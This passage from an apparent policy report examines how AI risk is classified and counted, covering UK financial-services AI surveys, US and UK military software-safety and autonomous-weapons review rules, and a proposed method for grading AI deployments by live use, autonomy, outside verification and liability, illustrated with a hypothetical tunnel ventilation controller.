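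*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition of one of the most detailed surveys. The Bank of England produced it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. According to Lewis Silkin, 86 percent of the 196 firms used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. Third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems and 53 percent of those that firms considered highly material. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54 percent of the reported relationships with such suppliers. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

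Four-fifths of the survey's respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. A regulator could use these answers to find the few deployments that deserve a closer look, but only if it could trace each answer to a particular firm.

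Comparisons with earlier years need care. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the questions and the mix of firms had changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The ten largest users accounted for 62 percent of the highly material systems. Supervisors could learn a lot by talking only to those ten firms, but they would miss a model that twelve small banks share.

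British politicians and regulators disagree about whether this monitoring is enough. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the Bank of England and the FCA were "not doing enough" about AI's risks to consumers and the financial system (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence*). The committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach, but Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

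The Bank collects better data on AI adoption than most authorities, but it conducts its survey every two years, and a supplier can change a model overnight. Reports between surveys would help. According to Legal 500, the FCA has announced that firms will have to report significant AI failures and near misses under the rules that already cover major incidents. Much will depend on how the FCA defines "significant", because a threshold applied to each firm separately would still miss the 90-minute block at the twelve banks.

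Adoption surveys also can't measure the risk from AI that other people use. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, concluded that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. A bank that used no AI would score zero on every measure of adoption but would still face the same attackers as other banks.

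## Thresholds in defence

Few of the civilian rules on AI apply to armed forces. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, the American memorandum on high-impact AI exempts national security systems, and most proposals for civilian incident reporting exclude the military. The EU exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its drone-detection software to the police to guard a football match, the Act can apply to that use.

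Armed forces classify their own deployments under rules that they or their governments wrote. American and British rules determine how thoroughly to test software, who must approve a weapon, which AI projects need a recorded justification and which accidents to investigate. A system can rank at the top of one of these scales and not appear on another. The American military rules may move closer to the civilian ones. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the policy is to be as consistent with the civilian memorandum as is appropriate.

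### The software matrix in MIL-STD-882E

*MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 safety standard from the US Department of Defense, sets out how much checking a piece of software needs. Engineers first rate the worst mishap a hazard could cause. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause death or permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. The two lower ratings are marginal and negligible. The standard also sets thresholds for environmental damage.

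The engineers then decide how much control the software has over the hazard:

- **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap.
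- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** a person or another system must complete the software's command, or the software supplies safety-critical information for decisions. In both cases there are several independent safeguards.
- **Influential:** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting on it.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety information.

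The two ratings together give a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. If the developers don't finish the work for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official must decide whether to accept that risk.

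Like the rail criteria, the matrix doesn't require a failure rate for the software, which is its main advantage for AI.

### A target-ranking tool and a ship's gun

Suppose an army uses an AI tool to rank vehicles in drone footage as possible targets. An analyst checks each one before a commander decides whether to strike. The worst error would be to mistake a bus full of civilians for a military truck, so the severity is catastrophic. If the analyst has other intelligence and plenty of time, engineers could classify the tool as influential, which gives index 3.

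At first the analyst checks 80 vehicles in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. Later the tool supplies 480, which leaves one minute for each. The ranking may now largely determine what the commander sees. Engineers could reasonably move the tool to the redundant fault-tolerant category, at index 2. But that category is meant for tools with several independent safeguards, and if a hurried analyst is the only safeguard, there is a good argument for index 1. The tool's code has not changed, so the army would need to reclassify it when the workload changes, not only when the vendor updates it.

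A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval is easier to classify. It could shoot down a friendly aircraft, so the severity is again catastrophic. The gun is autonomous if the crew can't stop it in time, and semi-autonomous if an independent device can block shots at friendly aircraft, but the index is 1 in both cases. An override lowers the index only for less severe hazards, which is sensible because overrides can fail too.

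The matrix gives less guidance on what engineers should do after they reach index 1. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, engineers must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons under the standard. Reading code reveals less about how a neural network will behave than about how conventional software will, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of learned numbers. Engineers would therefore have to rely more on realistic tests and on fixed limits outside the model.

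Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and versions they used.

### Senior review under directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers the approval of autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by a person. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop". The directive requires designs that let commanders and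 operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt.

The ship's gun would probably be exempt from senior review, even though it could need the most rigorous software checks. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Navies have used such guns for decades, so the exemption is reasonable for familiar designs. It is harder to defend if a manufacturer replaces the gun's fixed rules with a learned model, because the exemption depends on the gun's role and supervision, not on how its software recognises a missile.

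The ranking tool avoids the review because a person selects the targets. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should explicitly include software that directs weapons, since that software increasingly makes the decisions that lead to a strike. Their definition would still cover only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude the ranking tool as long as a person approved each target, even if that person considered it for only one minute.

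The review has other gaps. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities (DefenseScoop, 2023), and the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. It described later official statements as more ambiguous. The number of reviews alone therefore can't show how many autonomous weapons exist.

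NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the rule. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

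The Pentagon has changed how it approves weapons that shoot down drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials can grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and they must explain every refusal in writing.

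Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense, but much depends on whether officials treat a retrained model as a new configuration. The requirement to justify refusals also gives a busy official a reason to approve. According to the official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these systems in operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

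### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers far more than weapons. It applies to decision-support tools, logistics planning, language models in human resources and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones and office assistants whose output carries little risk. The target-ranking tool is clearly in scope, although the American directive would not require a senior review of it.

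JSP 936 also has a threshold for approval. If officials assess an AI component's risk as "major" or above, they should record why they chose AI over existing technology and have the ministry's AI governance chain agree to it. But JSP 936 uses "should" for recommended good practice and "must" for requirements, so a team could skip the most useful record without breaking a rule.

Other provisions would help with the ranking tool. Teams must identify which digital systems in scope are AI-based. When an AI system advises an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the AI has. The analyst with one minute per vehicle might have other sources but no time to use them.

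The ministry described JSP 936 in 2024 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. By its 2025 progress report, each of its major organisations had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to UK Defence Journal. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so the next review is due around November 2026.

### Mishap classes and cheap drones

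The American armed forces classify accidents by injury and cost. The dollar limits below took effect in October 2019, and the Pentagon raises them from time to time.

| Class | Injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | At least $2.5 million, or the destruction of an aircraft other than a smaller drone |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
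| C | At least one day away from work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | Minor injury | $25,000 to $60,000 |

These limits suit expensive equipment better than the cheap drones that the Pentagon now wants in large numbers. Suppose a faulty update to an AI navigation system causes 40 separate crashes in a month, each destroying a $20,000 drone. No crash would reach Class D on cost, but the total loss of $800,000 would be Class B if it happened in one accident. As with the twelve banks, somebody would have to group the cases by software version to see the problem.

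The classes also aren't designed for a strike that works as planned but hits the wrong people. If the ranking tool contributed to an attack on a bus, the natural place to record it would be the Pentagon's system for tracking civilian harm. That system has deteriorated, according to Military Times. A review by the Pentagon's inspector general, released in May 2026, found that staff had left or moved, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to improper targeting of civilians.

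### The AI Now Institute's critique

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the defence sector is abandoning safety thresholds that predate AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's influence.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate risks and that society, through its institutions, should decide which risks to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American institutions set such limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they reject competition with China as a reason to do without limits. Nobody has set comparable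 limits for AI, and they argue that AI companies have set their own instead.

Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. A traditional safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system meets an existing limit for a specific use in a defined environment. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set the limit. Similarly, "red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, while AI companies use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

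Conventional safety engineering can set numerical limits on failure. Under one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent. A promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" sets no such limit. Ortega's proposed national security case could have the same weakness if its claims were that broad.

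Khlaaf and Myers West use Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated generative AI, as their military example. They say that it tested general capabilities instead of starting from established defence methods, and that its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. In their view, a model's score on general tasks is weak evidence of whether it can identify targets. They compare this to aviation, where regulators don't certify a generic aircraft for every purpose.

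The paper's criticism of vocabulary is convincing, because an official who reads "safety case" may assume that somebody has analysed a particular use. Its claim that thresholds have loosened is harder to establish. MIL-STD-882E still has its risk matrix, and the paper doesn't compare the failure rates the Pentagon accepts now with those it accepted before. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that some AI programmes haven't used the methods that would show whether they meet a threshold.

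A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives that conclusion some support. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office responsible for those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts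 in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

### Operational need and human judgement

Defence officials and writers reply that delay can also kill people. Hegseth said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Bondar and Mande write that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. They want American forces to experiment in exercises now and evaluate systematically how the systems fail.

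This is a strong argument for defensive weapons. Suppose drones would kill four soldiers at a base during a six-month safety review, and an AI-controlled gun would save three of them. If the gun has a 1 percent chance of shooting down a helicopter with ten people on board in that time, the expected loss is 0.1 lives, so the base should use it. Above 30 percent, the expected loss exceeds the three lives saved. Operational need can justify a higher failure rate than a civilian regulator would accept, but the commander still needs a credible estimate of that rate. The calculation is much harder for the ranking tool, because it is difficult to estimate how many lives a faster list of targets saves.

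The other defence is that people remain responsible. The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control" and says that compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does. This lets it treat logistics planning software differently from a missile, but it requires evidence that the person responsible can actually exercise control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested asking how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

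As with the grid planners, an army could test human control in an exercise by adding obviously civilian vehicles to the ranked list and counting how many the analysts approve.

### What is known about military use in 2026

Official statements and news reports show that the US military is expanding its use of AI, but they give much less information about frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but a contract doesn't show that a model is in live use. Bondar and Mande report that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal Pentagon programme. They say that people use the software, so it is better evidence of deployment than the contracts are.

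NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Pentagon push to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. This does not establish whether a frontier model helped choose a particular target, how often the model was wrong or how long a person spent checking its output.

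Suppliers' own restrictions are becoming a less reliable limit on military use of AI. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). According to a C4ISRNET headline from around 1 October, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. If a company can't enforce a ban on a particular use, its published terms are poor evidence that the military doesn't use its model that way.

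Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew when a system fails could exploit it. But Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military classification and corporate secrecy together prevent independent scrutiny. The GAO's survey shows that an auditor can publish totals for a group of military AI projects. The Pentagon could publish each year how many weapons undergo senior review, receive a waiver or qualify for an exemption. Those totals would show whether the 2019 statement about senior reviews still holds, and an enemy would learn very little from them.

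## Deployments without verification or liability arrangements

A hypothetical company runs a long road tunnel in Europe and uses an AI system to control the ventilation fans. If the fans run too slowly, exhaust fumes build up. If they blow the wrong way during a fire, they can push smoke towards people trying to escape. The company's annual report describes the system, and the system's logs record every command, so nobody doubts that it runs the fans by itself. But only the vendor has tested it. The contract caps the vendor's liability to the company at one year's fee, and nobody has worked out who would compensate injured drivers.

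A deployment can be well documented and perform a safety function even though no outsider has verified it. It may also lack a liability arrangement, meaning a law, contract or insurance policy that settles who pays for harm. A regulator or researcher then has to decide whether it still counts as a safety-relevant event, and whether either gap should change how it is classified.

### Four ways to count it

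A register or dataset could:

- count the tunnel's system like any other deployment;
- leave it out until an outsider has verified it;
- count it as a hazard because nobody has verified it;
- count it and record each gap in a separate field.

Counting all deployments has some support. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, recommends that governments require public registration of AI deployments in high-stakes fields. Each entry would list the developer, the deployer, the intended use, known limitations and the history of modifications. Registration would not require outside verification. The recommendations gathered notable support at the meeting but do not represent a consensus.

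*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers without licences or mandatory standards. These would cover only frontier models, so the tunnel wouldn't appear in them, but the same reasoning applies to deployments, since an authority that knows what exists can decide later what to regulate. However, users of a register that only counts deployments can't tell a tested controller from an untested one.

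Leaving out unverified systems would defeat the purpose of a safety register, because those are the systems the authority knows least about. The exclusion would suit a list of approved products, where buyers want to see only what somebody has checked. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found that organisations had put machine-learning systems into public use without ensuring the properties that keep people safe. It also noted that many safety standards don't directly cover machine learning. An independent engineer might therefore have no suitable standard for testing the tunnel's controller, and if the register excluded unverified systems, the newest kinds would stay off it longest.

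A regulator can reasonably require prior approval, barring the company from running the controller until an outsider has tested it. But the authority still needs a record of the deployment if the company runs the controller without approval or if no approval rule exists.

Missing verification is not itself a path to harm, so an unverified system is not necessarily a hazard. The committee's accuracy figures could be cited for the opposite view, since an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on a well-known image recognition test, while critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering can have failure rates below one in a billion. But a billing chatbot does not become a hazard because nobody has tested it. The tunnel's controller is a hazard because a wrong command can fill an escape route with smoke, and it would still be one after a successful test, though a less worrying one.

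Separate fields avoid these problems but add two questions to the form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes similar verification records for companies' safety commitments. These would name the assessing body, the scope of testing, the remaining risks and the date of the next review. With such records for deployments like the tunnel, a researcher could count every deployment and an insurer could look only at the verified ones. Separate fields are the best of the four answers for a register or dataset, provided that different people would fill them in the same way.

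### Grading the evidence

A coder can grade a deployment by answering four questions in order.

| Question | Possible answers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system live? | Confirmed, reported, claimed, not live | Logs or an inspection for "confirmed"; a dated account of specific actions for "reported"; a general announcement is only "claimed" |
| What may it do without a person? | Informs, recommends, acts after approval, acts alone, unknown | Control settings, operating procedures, or records of who approved a command |
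| Has an outsider verified it? | Done, absent, unknown | A test report for "done"; a statement by the operator or an authority that nobody has tested it for "absent" |
| Who pays for harm? | Settled, disputed, absent, unknown | The applicable law, the contracts and the insurance policies |

The first question is whether the system is in live use, because the others matter much less if it is still in a laboratory. The grades for live use record how sure the coder is, like the "known" and "potential" labels in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy.

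An entry that marks testing as "done" should also give the result, because a system can be tested and fail. Outside testers found, for example, that the widely used sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases. The entry also needs the software version and the test date, because a test of February's software is weak evidence about a March update.

Liability is "settled" if it is clear who must pay, and "disputed" if the parties or the courts disagree. It is "absent" only if somebody has examined the law, the contracts and the insurance and found that victims would have nobody to claim from. That will be rare, because ordinary negligence law usually gives an injured person someone to sue. The tunnel contract limits what the vendor owes the company, but not necessarily what either of them owes an injured driver.

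Applied to the tunnel and to two real cases from the electricity industry, the procedure gives these grades:

| Deployment | Live | Authority to act | Verification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel ventilation (hypothetical) | Confirmed | Acts alone | Absent | Unknown |
| Dispatch agent in Xinchang, China | Reported | Acts alone, by Xinhua's account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Machine learning for grid operators at ERCOT, Texas | Claimed at most | Would inform and recommend | Unknown | Unknown |

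The Xinchang agent is coded "unknown" for verification because Xinhua cites no independent measurement, but State Grid may have commissioned a test without publishing the report. Coding it "absent" would mean that no verification took place, which the coder has not established.

The World Internet Conference faced the same problem when it compared how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It warns that a failure to find evidence doesn't mean a country lacks an arrangement. Yet its researchers answered "no" to a detailed question whenever they found no evidence in their listed sources. Countries publish very different amounts, so one that discloses little can appear less prepared than it is.

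If "unknown" looks better than "absent", recording silence as "unknown" gives a company with something to hide a reason to stay quiet. Asking the company in writing would solve this. If the tunnel company ignored such a request for two months, the register could record that it had refused to answer.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive contained a comparable rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care, which the provider could have tried to rebut. Publishing nothing would not by itself have triggered the presumption.

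### What a count of verified systems misses

Suppose a country has 100 live deployments. Outsiders have verified 40 of them, and 2 of those cause harm. Of the 60 that nobody has verified, 12 cause harm.

| Deployments counted | Number | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Unverified only | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 14 | 14% |

A dataset that included only verified systems would leave out 12 of the 14 harmful deployments and show a harm rate of 5 percent, so a minister who relied on it would underestimate the danger by almost two-thirds.

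The figures don't show that verification prevents harm. Careful operators may be more likely both to pay for a test and to train their staff, or companies may send only their simplest systems for testing. Testing the remaining 60 systems would cut the number of harmful ones from 12 to 3 if verification accounted for the whole difference, and would leave it at 12 if verification accounted for none. To measure the effect of verification, researchers would have to compare verified and unverified systems that do the same job in similar places.

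Confusing "unknown" with "absent" would also distort the figures. Suppose instead that a researcher has found no test reports for the 60 systems, but 20 of them have confidential reports. One of those 20 is harmful. The other 40 are truly unverified, and 11 of them are harmful, a rate of 27.5 percent. If she codes all 60 as "absent", she gets a rate of 20 percent, which makes untested systems look safer than they are. She also tells the regulator that 60 systems need a test when only 40 do.

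The opposing argument is that many announcements describe systems that aren't in use or aren't AI. The Chinese planning agent from the trade event may not be running on any grid, and the "machine-learning sensor networks" in nuclear plants may be conventional software. A register that included every such claim would overstate how much AI is in use.

Suppose that 30 of the 60 unverified systems never went live. The 12 harmful ones must all be among the other 30, so the rate for unverified systems is 40 percent. The rate for all live systems is 14 out of 70, or 20 percent, instead of 14 percent. Counting the false entries therefore overstates adoption and understates the risk of each deployment.

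The objection is therefore right about announcements, but requiring verification is the wrong remedy. It would exclude the tunnel's controller, which is certainly live but which nobody has verified, and it could admit a system that passed an outside laboratory's tests but was never put into use. Asking whether a system is in live use removes the false entries and keeps the tunnel's controller.

A register of AI deployments should eventually drop systems that turn out not to be AI, although conventional software can do as much damage, as Knight Capital's trading software did. Until someone has checked whether a system uses AI, the register could keep its entry and mark the technology as unconfirmed.

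### Audits of AI developers

Suppose the vendor built the tunnel's controller on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. An outside auditor has confirmed that the developer protects the model from theft, follows its own safety policy and tests whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The tunnel company might mistakenly enter "done" under verification because of this audit.

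That would be a mistake, because the auditor never examined the tunnel. Nobody has checked what the controller does when soot covers a smoke detector, or whether the fans can reverse as quickly as the software assumes. The Future Society similarly argues that existing documentation requirements focus on a system as its makers designed it, but harmful behaviour often comes from how a model interacts with later training, the surrounding software and its users.

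Without verification or liability arrangements, accidents are harder to investigate. According to the Future Society, investigators often can't determine which AI system was involved, how it differed from the original model or where else it was running. Confidentiality clauses make this worse because they usually prevent developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. As a result, neither the developer, who understands the model, nor the deployer, who sees its effects on site, can trace the fault alone.

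Similarly, a certificate for an organisation's management of AI is evidence that the organisation has procedures for managing AI, but not that its AI will operate equipment such as fans correctly. The World Internet Conference counts these certificates as a basic sign that a country has some capacity for independent verification.

The verification field should therefore record whether the outsider tested the general model, the vendor's product or the installation itself. For the tunnel, a useful test would run the controller for a month without letting it control the fans, while an independent engineer compared its outputs with those of the old controls. The engineer would also simulate blocked sensors and fires in different parts of the tunnel. An audit of the developer could still help with other questions, such as whether the developer would warn customers before changing the model.

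### Whether missing liability makes a deployment more dangerous

A missing liability arrangement hurts people who can't get compensation. It can also make accidents more likely, because a company that won't have to pay for harm has less reason to prevent it.

Suppose a separate smoke sensor, which can override the AI system, costs the tunnel company €40,000 a year. It would cut the annual chance of a serious ventilation failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Such a failure would do €10 million of harm, so the sensor would prevent an average of €90,000 of harm a year. The company would buy it if it expected to pay the full €10 million, but if it expected to pay only €2 million, the sensor would save it an average of €18,000 a year, which is less than the sensor costs. The gap in liability would then leave a serious ventilation failure ten times as likely as it would be with the sensor.

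Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already have legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. If so, a country with no AI liability law can still have a liability arrangement.

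But liability deters carelessness only if a victim is likely to win. The Future Society notes that most countries' default rules require claimants to prove that a particular party was negligent. This is very hard when the harm comes from decisions by several companies, none of which was careless on its own. After a fire in the tunnel, the vendor could blame the sensors and the tunnel company could blame the software. Both could be partly right, so a claimant might lose to each of them. The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for serious AI incidents where proving fault is impractical.

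The tunnel company still has reasons besides compensation to be careful. After a fatal fire, the tunnel might stay closed for months and its managers could face prosecution. If those risks are enough to make the company buy the sensor, the gap in liability determines only who pays. The gap probably affects safety more where inspectors seldom visit and accidents rarely make the news.

A liability arrangement may not cover all the damage an accident causes. In the American nuclear industry, Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get money quickly, but the damage can exceed it. If the cap were €100 million and an accident did €1 billion of harm, €900 million would go unpaid from that source. The cap also weakens the financial incentive to prevent the worst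 accidents, so nuclear safety has to depend heavily on licences and inspections.

Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Under a similar rule, the tunnel company would have to pay if a hacker reached the fans through an unprotected connection.

Aviation makes responsibility easier to trace. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, and authorities can audit the result. Kierans and colleagues add that aviation treats automation as a tool for which people remain accountable. This approach would be hard to copy for a learned model. According to the National Academies, established software validation methods generally don't suit machine learning, because developers don't build a learned model from a specification. An investigator may therefore have no written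 requirement to compare with the controller's decision to reverse the fans.

Kierans and colleagues propose that American law cap the liability of AI developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. They focus on companies that build frontier models, and they argue by analogy with other industries without measuring how liability changes behaviour. The proposal wouldn't transfer well to the tunnel, because a certificate for the developer could reduce the damages injured drivers can recover even if nobody had examined the ventilation.

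If the tunnel company's insurer adds an exclusion for losses caused by AI, the company's liability doesn't change, but the company has to pay for those losses itself and may not have the money. The coder should leave the liability status as it was and record the exclusion next to it.

Such an exclusion could improve safety or weaken it. A company that must cover its own losses may take more care, but it may also lose its most demanding outside critic. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on more than minimum compliance. An insurer has much less reason to ask who tested the tunnel's fans if its policy excludes AI.

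A missing liability arrangement should prompt the regulator to ask which precautions the company has decided not to buy. It shouldn't make a billing chatbot safety-relevant or automatically move the tunnel into a more serious category.

### European liability law from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will settle some of these cases. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers and certain other parties liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and explicitly covers AI and other software. Victims can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that claimants will get access to evidence, and courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

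A driver injured by smoke in the tunnel could therefore claim against the vendor without showing that anyone had been careless. But Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the vendor sold and installed the controller in November, the older rules would apply, while an identical controller first sold and installed in January would fall under the new ones. A register that recorded these dates would help a coder to grade both.

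The grade also depends on the country. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of them had published draft bills as of June, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also describes uneven progress. A private person normally can't rely on a directive against a company until it becomes national law, so "disputed" may be the right grade for a while in a country that misses the deadline.

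The new rules fill only part of the gap left by the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in early 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault in using or supplying an AI system had caused harm, partly by letting courts presume causation. Kierans and colleagues wrote that without it, claimants might not get the documents they need. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses that concern by providing access to evidence in claims about defective products.

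Product liability law offers less help when the operator is at fault rather than the product. If the controller warned the tunnel's staff three times about a blocked sensor and they ignored the warnings, the software may have had no defect, so an injured driver would have to prove the tunnel company's negligence under national law. The coder should therefore grade liability separately for the vendor and the operator, because one can be settled while the other is not.

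### How fear of liability affects records

Clearer liability could also make harm harder to count. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, tries to explain why companies haven't shared their incident records in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database. A company that records how its system hurt someone may have to give that record to the victim's lawyers. Records that describe causes honestly and in detail are the most useful to both engineers and claimants.

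McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Many companies still collect complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. The Future Society's experts agreed that fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators discourages disclosure. They also thought purely mandatory systems could lead companies to file poor reports just to comply.

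A change in how often operators record incidents could mislead anyone measuring the effect of the new European law. Suppose that AI systems in a country's tunnels cause 20 harmful incidents a year and operators record 15 of them. After the law changes, better precautions reduce the incidents to 14, but nervous operators record only 7. Recorded incidents fall by 53 percent, although actual incidents fall by only 30 percent.

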